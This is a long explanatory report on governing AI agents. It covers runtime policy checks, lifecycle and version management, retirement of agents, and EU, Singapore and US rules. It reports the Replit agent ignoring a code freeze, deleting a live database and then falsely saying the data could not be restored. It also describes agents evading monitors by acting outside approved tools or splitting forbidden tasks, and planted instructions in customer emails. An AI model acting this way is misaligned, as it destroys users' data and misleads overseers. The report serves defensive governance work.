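In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes. According to Fortune (2025), a "code and action freeze" was in force, and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But these instructions were only text for the model to follow, and nothing in Replit's software enforced them.

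The agent also had far too much access. It could directly change the app's database, and SaaStr had not realised that the app used this one database for both testing and live data. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that destroyed the data.

The agent then told Lemkin that the database could not be restored because it had destroyed every version. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reported that Lemkin found the restore function did work. Replit had documented that the function covered database changes, according to The Stack. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing better now, they would have challenged the agent's account.

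A separate live database that the agent had no permission to change would have prevented the deletion, without any path-based policy. An approval step in the database software, outside the model's control, could also have worked if Lemkin had rejected the command. Replit announced separate databases within days. According to its current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can read it only through a read-only copy. Changes to the database's structure take effect when the user publishes the app, after the user is warned about possible data loss and approves.

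However, separate databases do not enforce a code freeze. On July 20, Lemkin declared another freeze and reported that the agent broke it within seconds. The software would have to reject every change during a freeze to enforce it. In the notation of *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, the freeze would be part of Σ, and a policy would return 1 for any attempt to write.

Public accounts of the incident rely mainly on Lemkin's posts and screenshots, although Replit's chief executive confirmed that the agent had deleted live data. The agent's famous explanation that it had "panicked" is text that a model generated when someone asked what had gone wrong, so a log of the commands and their results would be much better evidence.

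### Costs and limits

Checking every action takes time. On a single laptop, Shaw's system could typically give one customer's agents 58.5 decisions a second, with 99% of answers arriving within half a second. Saving the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision when the server was not busy. The delay would hardly matter to the retailer, whose 40 agents together take 1,200 consequential actions an hour, or one every three seconds. It could matter to a company with thousands of agents, or one whose agents have to react within milliseconds.

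The retailer also has to decide what happens when the policy engine breaks down. Stopping the agents delays customers' refunds, but letting them continue means that nothing checks their payments. The product that Shaw tested lets actions continue by default and records the gap in checking, so a company that wants them to stop has to change the setting. For refunds, stopping is the better choice.

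False blocks are likely to do more harm than the delay. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* recommends first running a new policy in a mode that only flags actions, so the company can see how much ordinary work it would have interrupted. However, *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that small pieces of code that check an action beforehand can increase the number of tasks an agent completes, because they prevent mistakes that would ruin the rest of the task. For example, the refund tool could reject a refund for the wrong order while the agent can still find the right one.

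Code can easily check a rule like "no more than two refunds per customer per month", but "treat customers fairly" is too vague to turn into code. Kekatos and colleagues applied their general rules to R-Judge, a collection of agent records in which most unsafe cases depend on the meaning of text. The rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. The retailer could have a language model judge fairness, but the model might give a different answer the next time, so an auditor could not replay the decision. It would help to record the model's verdict as a step in the path and have ordinary code decide what to do with it.

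Detailed logs are also a privacy risk. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log may contain the whole task and any personal data the agent retrieved, which makes it a valuable target for attackers. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* suggests giving auditors basic facts about each decision and restricting the full content to people investigating an incident. The retailer could also store customers' emails separately and put only their fingerprints in the hash chain. Deleting an email would then leave the chain intact, although nobody could fully reconstruct the decision that used it.

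An agent that can write its own code may act outside the channel the software monitors, for example by sending email without the approved tool. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* acknowledges that its approach cannot rule this out, and recommends limiting such agents' ability to run code or confining them to a closed environment. An agent that could see its own policy scores might also learn to split a forbidden task into steps that each look harmless.

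The retailer can make the checks much harder to bypass by keeping the payment password in the refund tool, where the agent cannot read it. It should also compare the bank's list of refunds with its own log every day. If a refund appears only on the bank's list, either it was made outside the refund tool or its record was lost, and the retailer should pause the agent until someone finds out which happened.

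## Managing an agent from approval to retirement

If the retailer pauses its refund agent over an unexplained refund, somebody has to decide whether to repair it, restart it or get rid of it. Lifecycle management covers such decisions from the first proposal to the final shutdown. For the refund agent, the stages might look like this, with invented details:

| Stage | Input | Decision | Who decides | Record |
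|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal and risk assessment | The job, the tools and data it needs, and the ways it could lose money | Whether to build the agent, and in which risk class | Finance director, on a proposal from the head of customer service | Signed risk assessment naming the owner and purpose |
| Testing | Past claims with known answers, and emails containing hidden instructions | Whether the agent is ready for real customers | Finance director, after the payments engineer confirms that the limits work | Test results for the exact versions tested |
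| Limited release | Results from 5% of claims, with an employee approving every refund | Whether to expand, extend or end the trial | Finance director | Trial report and an "active" registry entry |
| Routine operation | Samples of refunds, complaints and alarms | Whether to keep the agent for another six months | Head of customer service | Review notes and the next review date |
| Change | The proposed change and a list of the parts it affects | How much to retest, and whether to release the new version | Finance director for the model, tools or limits, and the head of customer service for the rest | New version number, test results and approval |
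| Suspension | An alarm, a complaint or a supplier's warning | Whether to stop the agent or remove some of its powers, and when to restart it | Any customer-service employee can stop it, but only the head of customer service can restart it | Time, reason, unfinished claims and conditions for restarting |
| Retirement | A replacement, or a purpose that has ended | Whether to shut the agent down for good | Head of customer service and finance director | List of cancelled credentials, transferred claims and deleted data |

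The proposal should also describe what would make the agent unnecessary, such as a payment system that handles refunds itself. Otherwise, people have little reason to retire an agent that still works.

A limited release can mislead if it is too short. For example, a retailer that tests an agent only in October will miss the returns that follow Christmas. If its returns policy doesn't change during the trial, the retailer also won't learn how the agent handles a new one.

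*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for writing legal controls on agents into contracts, recommends narrowing an agent's powers instead of fully suspending it when a complete stop would cause large losses. For example, the retailer could take away the agent's refund tool but let it keep drafting replies.

A suspended agent keeps its memory and its place in the registry so that it can restart. This is convenient if the suspension lasts a week, but leaving an agent suspended for a year is risky because everyone may forget about it. The suspension record should include a date by which the head of customer service must restart or retire the agent.

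### The Trustworthy Agent Development Lifecycle

In September 2026, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues proposed a similar sequence, the Trustworthy Agent Development Lifecycle (TADL), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*. Each of its six phases ends in a gate, a set of conditions the team must meet before continuing. An agent that fails a gate goes back to the previous phase.

| TADL phase | Main conditions at the gate | Closest stage for the refund agent |
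|---|---|---|
| Specification | The team has settled the risk class, the applicable regulations and the main threats | Proposal and risk assessment |
| Design | Reviewers have approved the tool permissions, the oversight plan and the privacy protections | Proposal and risk assessment |
| Training and fine-tuning | The model passes tests on scenarios it has not seen, and the team has documented the training data | None, since the supplier trains the model |
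| Evaluation | No critical failure remains unresolved, and a responsible person accepts the remaining risks | Testing |
| Deployment | Monitoring is running, and the team has plans for incidents and for going back to an earlier version | Limited release |
| Monitoring | Incidents stay below a set rate, and the team repeats its evaluations on schedule and after changes | Routine operation and change |

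TADL requires more detail than the retailer's sequence before anyone builds the agent. For example, its design phase requires a table of tool permissions and a policy on what the agent may remember. The training phase is less useful to a company that buys its model, though the retailer could ask its supplier for the test results.

TADL also leaves out retirement. It covers suspension only indirectly, through the incident plan and the ability to restore an earlier version. A company could follow all six phases and still have no procedure for removing an agent that nobody needs.

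The framework requires a maximum incident rate but doesn't specify a figure, so two companies could pass the same gate with very different agents. Syed and colleagues derived TADL from earlier writing on software development and risk management. They state that it "has not been tested, instantiated, or validated in a production agentic deployment".

Their worked example, also hypothetical, is an agent that writes clinical notes. A doctor reviews every note at first, and later the hospital continuously checks a sample. The hospital also tracks how often doctors make substantial edits, since a rise may mean that the agent is getting worse. The retailer could likewise track how often its employees correct replies before sending them, at almost no extra cost.

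### Keeping track of versions

An engineer investigating a bad refund from last March needs to know which version of the agent issued it. A label such as "Refund-agent-7" is useful only if someone recorded what that version contained.

*Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, published in August 2026 by Audrey Quessada-Vial of the consultancy PwC, adapts the methods that engineers use to track ordinary software. Every part that affects an agent's behaviour becomes a configuration item, including models, prompts, tools, policies and workflows. Nobody can edit an existing revision of an item, so any change creates a new revision. A release baseline lists the exact revisions that make up the system at a given time. For the agent that refunded the cracked kettle, the baseline would include model 4.2, instructions 12, refund tool 3 and policy version 9.

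Each revision moves only forward through six states: draft, validated, approved, released, deprecated and archived. ACM also records whether a revision has passed its quality checks, whether the evidence for it is complete, and whether a change elsewhere has affected it. A rule supplied by the company combines these facts and determines whether the agent may use that revision. The refund agent's instructions could therefore be approved and unchanged but still unusable until someone tests them with a new model.

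To find what a change affects, ACM follows the links between items. In simplified form, the calculation is:

impact(v) = max[start(v), t(impact(u₁)), t(impact(u₂)), …]

Here v is an item, and u₁, u₂ and so on are the items it depends on. In increasing order, an impact can be "none", "local" (someone changed this item) or "propagated" (something it depends on changed). The starting value, start(v), is "local" for the changed item and "none" for the others. The function t either passes an impact on or suppresses it, depending on the type of link. The software repeats the calculation until no value changes.

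Suppose the refund agent and the fraud agent both use model 4.2, and the retailer replaces it with 4.3. The software first flags the two agents, then the refund process that depends on both. Someone who checked only the items directly linked to the model would miss the process and might not test whether the two agents still work together.

Quessada-Vial tried this on a system with 13 items and 18 links. Changing a shared model affected nine items, but a check of direct links found only six and missed three workflows. The system was built to contain indirect links, and a careful person could have found all nine items in ten inspections. ACM would be more useful with thousands of items, but it has not been tested at that scale. The prototype also behaved as expected in 27 scenarios on three popular toolkits for building agents. Because Quessada-Vial defined both the rules and the expected results,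 this shows that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules prevent failures.

The method also works only if someone has recorded the links. In the headphones case, the fraud agent's instruction file depended on the finance department's policy on frequent claims. If the retailer had recorded that link, changing the policy in the spring would have flagged the file. Without that record, using ACM would not have revealed the problem, which the finance department also missed.

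### Reconstructing a past state

ACM reconstructs a past state by starting with the release baseline and applying each logged event in order up to the chosen moment. It can then show, for instance, that run 48213 was using instructions 12 at 14:02 and was waiting for the payment system.

This reconstructs the agent's setup and progress but does not reproduce the model's output. The same model may answer differently if an engineer runs the claim again. If the supplier has withdrawn model 4.2, the engineer cannot run that model.

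Memory is a bigger gap. Some agents save notes from one task and use them in later ones, but ACM lists managing long-term memory among the things it does not yet cover. If the refund agent had noted in January that one courier's signatures were unreliable, and then ignored that courier's signatures in March, the baseline would look normal. The retailer therefore needs to keep dated copies of the memory, or at least log which notes the agent retrieved for each claim.

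### Changes that need a new test

A supplier can change the refund agent without anyone at the retailer doing anything. The agent's software sends each request to a model on the supplier's servers. If the software is set to use the latest version, the supplier can replace the model overnight. The retailer's code and instructions stay the same, but the new model may interpret the instructions differently. For example, the old model might have treated an illegible signature as proof of delivery, while the new one treats it as missing, so the agent pays the claim.

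The retailer can reduce this risk by requesting an exact version. Its harness should also compare the version that the supplier reports with the approved one, and stop issuing refunds if they differ. This only postpones the change, because suppliers eventually withdraw old models. It is better to test the replacement while the old version is still available for comparison.

Tools can change in the same way. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that an outside tool can give an agent new powers without the deployer releasing any code. A courier's tracking tool might add a function for redirecting parcels, which the refund agent could then use even though nobody had approved it. The paper recommends that a company reapprove an agent, or restrict its permissions, when it gains a tool, a tool's interface changes, or it starts delegating to other agents.

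Syed and colleagues would also repeat the evaluation after a change of model, policy or environment. The amount of testing can depend on what changed:

| Change | Main risk | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Any of the agent's behaviour may change | Repeat all the tests, then a limited release |
| New instructions | A fix for one type of claim may spoil another | Repeat all the tests |
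| New or altered tool | The agent can do things nobody approved | Review its permissions and test attempts to misuse the tool |
| New returns policy | The agent applies the old rules | Test the affected claims, with employees approving refunds for the first week |
| Higher refund limit | Each mistake costs more, and fraud pays better | New risk assessment, and tests on larger claims |
| New type of product | The old tests no longer resemble real claims | Add new test cases before the agent handles the product |

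Counting the claims that only one model gets wrong can be a better way to compare two models than total error rates. Suppose the retailer runs 400 past claims through both models. The old model gets four wrong and the new one 14, including two that both get wrong. This leaves two claims that only the old model gets wrong and 12 that only the new one does. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1% of the time, so the new model is probably worse.

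The test claims should include the agent's past failures. A new model could make fewer mistakes overall but be worse at reading signatures, which would matter a great deal to a retailer that once lost $27,000 that way. The retailer also needs some new claims. If its engineers keep adjusting the instructions until the agent passes the same 400 claims, a good score will become a weaker predictor of how the agent handles new customers.

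### Retiring the agent

Suppose the retailer buys a payment system that handles refunds itself. Deleting the agent's software would leave behind its credentials, scheduled jobs and unfinished claims. The best order for dealing with these depends on why the retailer is retiring the agent. In a planned retirement, the agent should first stop taking new claims, but keep its access until employees have dealt with the open ones. If an attacker controls the agent, the retailer should cancel its access immediately and handle the claims afterwards.

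Scheduled jobs are easy to forget because they usually run in separate software. The refund agent works through a backlog every night, and another system may start it whenever a courier reports a lost parcel. Someone has to search for these triggers and remove them. Waiting to see whether anything starts is not enough, because a job that prepares the annual accounts might not run for another 11 months.

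The new handler of each unfinished claim needs to know what the agent has already done and promised. If the agent has told a customer to expect $60 by Friday, an employee who sees only that the claim is open may miss the deadline or restart the investigation. The handover record should name the person now responsible for each claim.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revocation, which immediately ends an agent's active session, from de-provisioning, which permanently removes its identity and permissions. An agent whose access has only been revoked may still be registered and trusted by other systems, so someone could reactivate it. De-provisioning means deleting the agent from the company's central identity system, cancelling all of its credentials and removing it from every access list. The company also has to transfer or close anything the agent owns, such as a folder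 of customers' photographs. The retailer should never reuse the name "refund-agent-7", because a forgotten access list might give a new agent the old one's permissions.

This is much harder if the agent has been using the customer-service department's shared login. Cancelling that login would also lock out the employees, so the retailer would have to change the password and update everything else that uses it.

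### Agents that the retired one created

The refund agent may have started other agents or given them some of its authority. Under the design in *Law at the Speed of AI*, revoking a credential also cancels every credential derived from it, including those of agents further down the chain. This rule is safe for an agent that exists only to help the refund agent.

Shutting down an agent's helpers along with it causes trouble when other agents rely on the same helpers. For example, if a refund agent and an exchange agent both authorise a fraud agent to check customers' orders, shutting down the fraud agent along with the refund agent would leave exchanges without fraud checks. *VERA* (2026), a design with a prototype, would withdraw only the authority that came from the refund agent. The fraud agent would keep working as long as someone else still authorised it, but would have to stop if it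 lost its last source of authority, even if another company ran it.

*VERA* requires software to calculate the effect of simultaneous revocations together. Suppose the retailer retires both the refund agent and the exchange agent, each of which authorises the fraud agent. If the software assessed each retirement separately, it would keep the fraud agent both times, because the other agent would still authorise it. But with both retired, the fraud agent has no authority left and should stop.

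The retailer can find most of these helpers by checking which agents its registry lists under the retired one. It should also set an alarm for any attempt to use the cancelled credentials. An attempt could come from an attacker, a forgotten job or an unregistered agent.

### Memory and logs

The retailer should treat the agent's memory differently from its logs. Most of the memory has no use after retirement because it exists to help with future claims. But the retailer may need the logs to explain past decisions if a customer disputes a refund months later. It should also keep the release baselines, since a log entry that mentions "instructions 12" is of little use if nobody can find those instructions.

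Syed and colleagues recommend limiting memory to a stated purpose and making it expire automatically, which leaves less to delete when the agent is retired. They also warn that people's rights over their data are hard to apply once the data is inside a memory system or a model's weights. If a supplier has used the retailer's claims to train a model, deleting the refund agent's notes will not remove what that model learned. The retailer should find out whether the supplier trains on claims before sending the first one.

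Some of the old agent's notes may be useful to its successor, such as a list of couriers whose tracking pages are often wrong. An employee should check the notes before the successor uses them, because the old agent may have saved a mistake or an instruction planted by a fraudster.

An agent registered on a blockchain may be impossible to delete completely. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes institutions for economies of AI agents, notes that a dormant agent's identifier, reputation record and references to old contracts would remain on the blockchain. It leaves the procedure for archiving and retiring such agents to future research.

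### Orphaned and unknown agents

An orphaned agent is one that keeps running after its owner has left or its purpose has ended. Rosenbacke and colleagues explain that an agent stores its instruction but not the reason for it, so it continues after the person who set it up has moved on. If the head of customer service left and nobody took over, the refund agent would keep paying claims, and its alarms might go to an inbox that nobody reads.

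According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, a 2026 survey found that 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents and only about a fifth had a procedure for retiring agents. They warn readers to treat the figures as rough because a vendor of control tools was behind the survey. The figures match those in a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry organisation, which collected 418 online responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, and the Cloud Security Alliance analysed the answers.

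The original survey finding was that 82% had discovered "previously unknown" agents in the past year, and 41% said this had happened more than once. The 82% figure doesn't measure how common orphaned agents are. An agent unknown to the security team may still have its own department's approval, and its owner may use it every day. An agent can also be registered and fully approved but no longer have an owner.

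In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 59% of respondents reported clear documentation of their agents' purposes and 68% reviewed permissions, but only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents. Just 19% were highly confident that they fully retired them. Companies seem to put more effort into starting agents than into retiring them, though the figures are self-reported and nobody inspected the systems.

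If the 418 responses were a random sample, chance would shift these percentages by only about four points in either direction. The choice of respondents and the wording of the questions could matter much more. Companies worried about agents may be more willing to answer the survey, and the sponsor benefits if the problem looks serious.

The survey also found that 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents. At least half of all respondents must therefore have been both highly confident and surprised by unknown agents in the past year. The Cloud Security Alliance sees this as a contradiction, and some of these people were probably overconfident. But a company that searches carefully will find more agents than one that never looks, so a discovery can also be a sign of good monitoring.

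Unknown agents most often turned up in internal automation tools (51%) and on language-model platforms (47%). The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* explains that building a workflow there can feel like creating a shortcut. An employee who connects a chatbot to the support inbox may not realise they have deployed an agent. A long approval form would probably make this worse, because people would avoid it. The retailer could instead have its automation tools register each new workflow by default, with very limited access until someone reviews it.

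About 65% of respondents reported at least one incident involving an agent in the past year. The published results do not show how many of these incidents involved unknown or orphaned agents, so they do not establish how dangerous such agents are.

Counting agents would produce better evidence than asking people about them. Researchers could compare several companies' active credentials with their agent registries and staff lists, then report how many agents had no current owner and what those agents could still do. The retailer could do this for its own 40 agents in a day or two. It could also connect the registry to its staff records, so that when an owner leaves, the agent is automatically reassigned to a deputy.

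Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving every agent an expiry date, after which it stops unless someone renews it. This is the most promising safeguard against orphaned agents because it works even when everyone has forgotten about them. But an expiry date could stop a useful agent at a bad time, so the owner and the deputy should both get a warning a month before. Renewal should take more than a click, or people will start approving renewals without thinking. For example, the head of customer service might have to state how many claims the agent settled in the past six months, how many it got wrong, and who will look after it for the next six.

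## What laws and official guidance require

The retailer does not have to give every agent an expiry date. The most detailed official guidance on agents, which Singapore published in 2026, is also voluntary. The European Union has binding rules, but the strictest ones cover only some agents and do not apply until December 2027. In the United States, NIST has published a draft in which it mainly asks how companies should identify and control their agents.

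### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released its framework in January 2026 and version 1.5 on 20 May. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build them or buy them. It has four parts, or "dimensions", which would apply to the refund agent roughly like this:

| Dimension | Main advice | At the retailer |
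|---|---|---|
| Assess and bound the risks upfront | Judge how likely and how serious a failure would be, then limit the agent's tools, data and autonomy | Read-only access to orders, and a $100 limit in the refund tool |
| Make humans meaningfully accountable | Divide up the responsibilities, set approval points, and check that approvals still work | An owner, trained approvers, and a record of how often they reject a refund |
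| Implement technical controls and processes | Test the agent, release it gradually, monitor it and control changes | Tests on past claims, then a trial on 5% of new ones |
| Enable end-user responsibility | Tell users what the agent can do and whom to contact, and train employees who work with it | A notice to customers, and practice for employees in settling claims by hand |

Most of the advice in IMDA's framework is worded as things organisations "should consider", and the framework sets no penalties. Kroehl writes that it "requires" each agent to carry a verifiable digital identity, but IMDA only recommends one. Companies that follow the advice still have their existing duties under contract, privacy and liability law.

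IMDA suggests dividing the work within an organisation among four groups. Senior managers decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security teams look for weaknesses, and users report problems. Outside the organisation, the framework distinguishes model developers, platform providers, companies that build the agent, suppliers of tools, deployers and end users. The organisation should use its contracts to settle who handles security, performance and data protection. If a supplier cannot provide basic features such as a log of tool calls, IMDA advises finding an alternative or giving the agent a narrower task. The framework does not determine who pays when something goes wrong.

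IMDA wants every agent to have its own cryptographically verifiable identity, issued and tracked by a central system. The record should show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user, and nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have. The identity should also be linked to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. This is weaker than Rosenbacke and colleagues' standard, which requires a named person rather than a committee or function. If the refund agent's identity were linked only to "customer service", the retailer would still have to work out who should explain the blender refunds.

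IMDA's advice on when an agent needs approval leaves a lot to the company. It suggests requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, and letting users add their own limits. It counts payments as irreversible, so on a strict reading an employee would have to approve even the $45 kettle refund. But it also describes an arrangement in which an agent needs approval only for payments above a set amount. The retailer could therefore set its limit at $10 or $10,000 and still say that it follows the framework.

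IMDA recommends that a company test an agent before launch to check whether it completes whole tasks, follows policy, uses its tools correctly and handles errors. The company should repeat the tests, because the same input can produce different results, and should test agents together as well as separately. After launch, it should set thresholds that trigger alerts, decide how to respond to each alert, and keep logs that nobody can delete. IMDA does not specify a pass rate or a minimum number of tests.

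### What version 1.5 added

IMDA revised the framework after feedback from more than 60 companies. Version 1.5 covers risks that arise between agents, such as when a support agent offers refunds that another agent blocks. It also lists system complexity and the use of agents run by outside suppliers as factors that make failures more likely.

IMDA also added advice to track how often human reviewers reject or change an agent's action and how long they take, since few rejections and very quick answers may mean that they have stopped reading. But few rejections may also mean that the agent is making good decisions. The retailer could tell the difference by planting false claims, though the framework does not suggest this.

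Version 1.5 also recommends reviewing changes according to their risk. A new model might need a full review, and a small prompt change only a light one. A light review seems too lenient for the refund agent, because rewording one line about missing parcels could lead it to pay hundreds of false claims. It makes more sense to judge a change by what it could affect than by its size.

Baker McKenzie, a law firm, also points to new material on how employees may lose basic skills when agents take over entry-level work.

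### When the EU AI Act treats an agent as high-risk

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model cover agents, though the Commission calls its thinking preliminary.

Most of the Act's duties on AI systems apply only to high-risk ones. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that an agent can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. Or its provider can intend it for use in one of eight areas listed in Annex III, such as education, employment or the administration of justice.

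The refund agent fits neither description, no matter how many payments it makes without approval. The retailer's fraud agent probably doesn't either, because the Act's entry on credit scoring makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. But an agent that ranked job applicants for the personnel department would be high-risk, even if a person made every final decision. A system in one of the eight areas can avoid being classed as high-risk if, for example, it does only a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people, as an agent that ranks applicants does.

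Many agents are sold for almost any office task, which makes their intended purpose hard to determine. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify a system as high-risk if its provider markets it for general use without consistently excluding high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed the agent sorting CVs. This reading could bring many general-purpose agents under the strict rules for high-risk systems.

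The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The consultation on them has closed, and Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, expects a final version by the end of 2026.

The retailer could also take on a provider's duties without building anything. Suppose it buys an office agent whose maker has clearly ruled out use in recruitment, and a manager then uses it to screen job applicants. This change of purpose would make the agent high-risk, so the law would treat the retailer as its provider.

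### Duties of providers and deployers

A provider under the Act is roughly what a developer is elsewhere. The term also includes a company that has a system built for it and puts it into service under its own name. For a hiring agent that the retailer buys from a supplier, the main duties would divide like this:

| Subject | Supplier (provider) | Retailer (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage the risks, write technical documentation and assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements | Follow the instructions, and tell employees and applicants about the system |
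| Human oversight | Design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively | Give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Logging | Build in automatic recording of events, and keep the logs it controls | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Registration | Enter itself and the system in the EU database before sale | None, unless the deployer is a public authority |
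| Problems | Correct the system and report serious incidents | Monitor the system, suspend it if it seems dangerous and tell the supplier |

Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice odd behaviour, interpret their output, override them, stop them and stay aware of automation bias. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, context and autonomy, so a more autonomous agent should need stronger ones.

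Article 14 does not specify which actions need approval or what share of mistakes reviewers must catch. A supplier could provide a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and the retailer could assign trained reviewers, who might still approve most of the agent's bad recommendations, as reviewers did in several of the oversight experiments. Green's proposal is more demanding because it would require an agency to show that its reviewers are effective before adopting a system.

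The minimum period for keeping logs also looks short for some agents. Chan and colleagues worried that bias in a hiring agent could go unnoticed for years. By then, a company that deleted its logs after six months might have no records of the biased decisions left to investigate.

The EU database lists systems, not running agents. It would list the supplier's hiring product once, however many companies used it, and would not show which instance rejected a particular applicant. A provider that relies on the exception for low-risk tasks must still register its system and record its reasons. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept this duty but shortened the form.

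Far fewer duties apply to agents that are not high-risk. If the refund agent wrote to customers directly, its provider would have to make sure they knew they were dealing with AI, unless this was obvious. The retailer would also have to help its employees understand AI, but would not have to guarantee that anyone reached a particular level. The law firm Steptoe notes that agents are also already subject to the EU's data protection and cybersecurity rules.

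AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* uses the example of a refund agent and advises companies to prepare to explain which model ran, what data it used, which policy allowed the payment and who could have stopped it. This is good advice, but the Act's logging rules would not require such a record for an ordinary refund agent.

### The dates now in force

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the EU postponed the rules in July through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main dates are now:

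| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, including on some forms of harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Rules on telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the eight listed areas, including hiring |
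| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

Outside the public sector, the high-risk rules will generally not apply to systems on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly. A supplier that launches a hiring agent in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design without meeting the rules. It is unclear whether replacing the agent's model would count as a significant change. If it would not, the agent could behave very differently from the 2027 version and still be exempt.

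### Whether the Act fits agents

In 2025 The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, examined these questions in the report *Ahead of the Curve*. *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025), a talk about that research, described how the Act applies to agents through its rules on both models and systems. The research matched possible safeguards to individual articles of the Act and assigned them to the companies that build and use an agent. According to *New Report Urges EU to Clarify Governance of AI Agents* (Werner, 2025), The Future Society also used the report to ask the EU to clarify how the law applies.

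*Regulating AI Agents* is more pessimistic, although two of its three authors also work at The Future Society. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company has a distinct role. Agents fit these assumptions poorly because they can adapt, pick up new tools and combine the work of several companies. The Act's performance measures, such as accuracy, are also poorly suited to an agent that takes hundreds of steps, and its oversight rules require human supervision of systems designed to work largely without it.

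They illustrate the problem with an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office shop. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked for them and at one point offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blazer. A later version did better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. The losses built up over many decisions, so no single output explains them.

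The example is weak evidence against the Act, which is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Neither a shop that loses its owner's money nor the blender refunds threaten any of these. An agent that rejected job applicants just as erratically would be a much better test, and the Act does cover it. The high-risk rules have not started to apply, so nobody can yet measure how well they work on agents.

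The criticism is more convincing when several companies are involved. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati discuss the EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. The code recognises that agents can cause harm together even when no single model's output is harmful, but it does not explain how to prevent this or whether the model developers are responsible for it.

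Enforcement is also divided. With some exceptions, the EU's AI Office supervises an agent if the same company or group of companies developed both the agent and its model. National authorities supervise most other agents and, generally, the businesses that deploy agents of either kind. If a hiring agent sold by a model developer went wrong at the retailer, the AI Office could investigate the developer while a national authority investigated the retailer. Each might need evidence held by the other.

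The Act seems to cover agents but not to have been designed around them. The Commission has left open the possibility of changing its approach. Its AI Office is monitoring developments, and a recent call for tenders includes work on testing agents' safety and security. The Digital Omnibus includes "Agentic AI" in a list of technologies that organisations refer to when they apply to assess high-risk systems. This may help show which assessors are competent to examine agents, but it adds no requirements for the agents themselves.

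### NIST's drafts

In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. NIST's cybersecurity centre published the most relevant document on identity, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents.

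A NIST concept paper raises the question of how organisations should identify, authenticate and control software that can act with little supervision, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. As Kroehl summarises the paper, companies often run agents under generic service accounts, without giving them separate identities or permissions.

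NIST published the paper as an initial public draft on 5 February, took comments until 2 April, and still lists it as a draft. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* explains that the project would build a demonstration in NIST's laboratories with commercially available products, then publish the lessons in a practical guide. The guide could save the retailer a lot of work, but the demonstration would mainly show that the products work together, not how many bad payments they prevent.

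A concept paper comes before the project it proposes, so companies have nothing to comply with yet. Even a finished guide would normally be voluntary for private businesses.

### Other official guidance

Some guidance is stricter because it deals with a particular product or threat. In May 2026, IMDA published advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts as a personal assistant through chat apps and came with limited security controls. IMDA advises against using it unmodified in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions, and against leaving it unsupervised for long periods. It also recommends using several agents with narrow jobs rather than one with unrestricted access. The retailer's refund agent would not meet the advice on supervision, because it works through its backlog alone every night.

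IMDA recommends taint tracing, a method in a draft on securing agents by Singapore's Cyber Security Agency. Engineers map every route untrusted information could take through the system. The retailer's engineers would follow a customer's email to the refund agent, its memory, the fraud agent and the payment system. They might find that a fraudster's hidden instruction could remain in the refund agent's notes after the original claim was closed.

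The Gradient Institute's report for the Australian government gives more attention to agents from different organisations, but it only lists options, so it does not bind companies either.

### From research to official text

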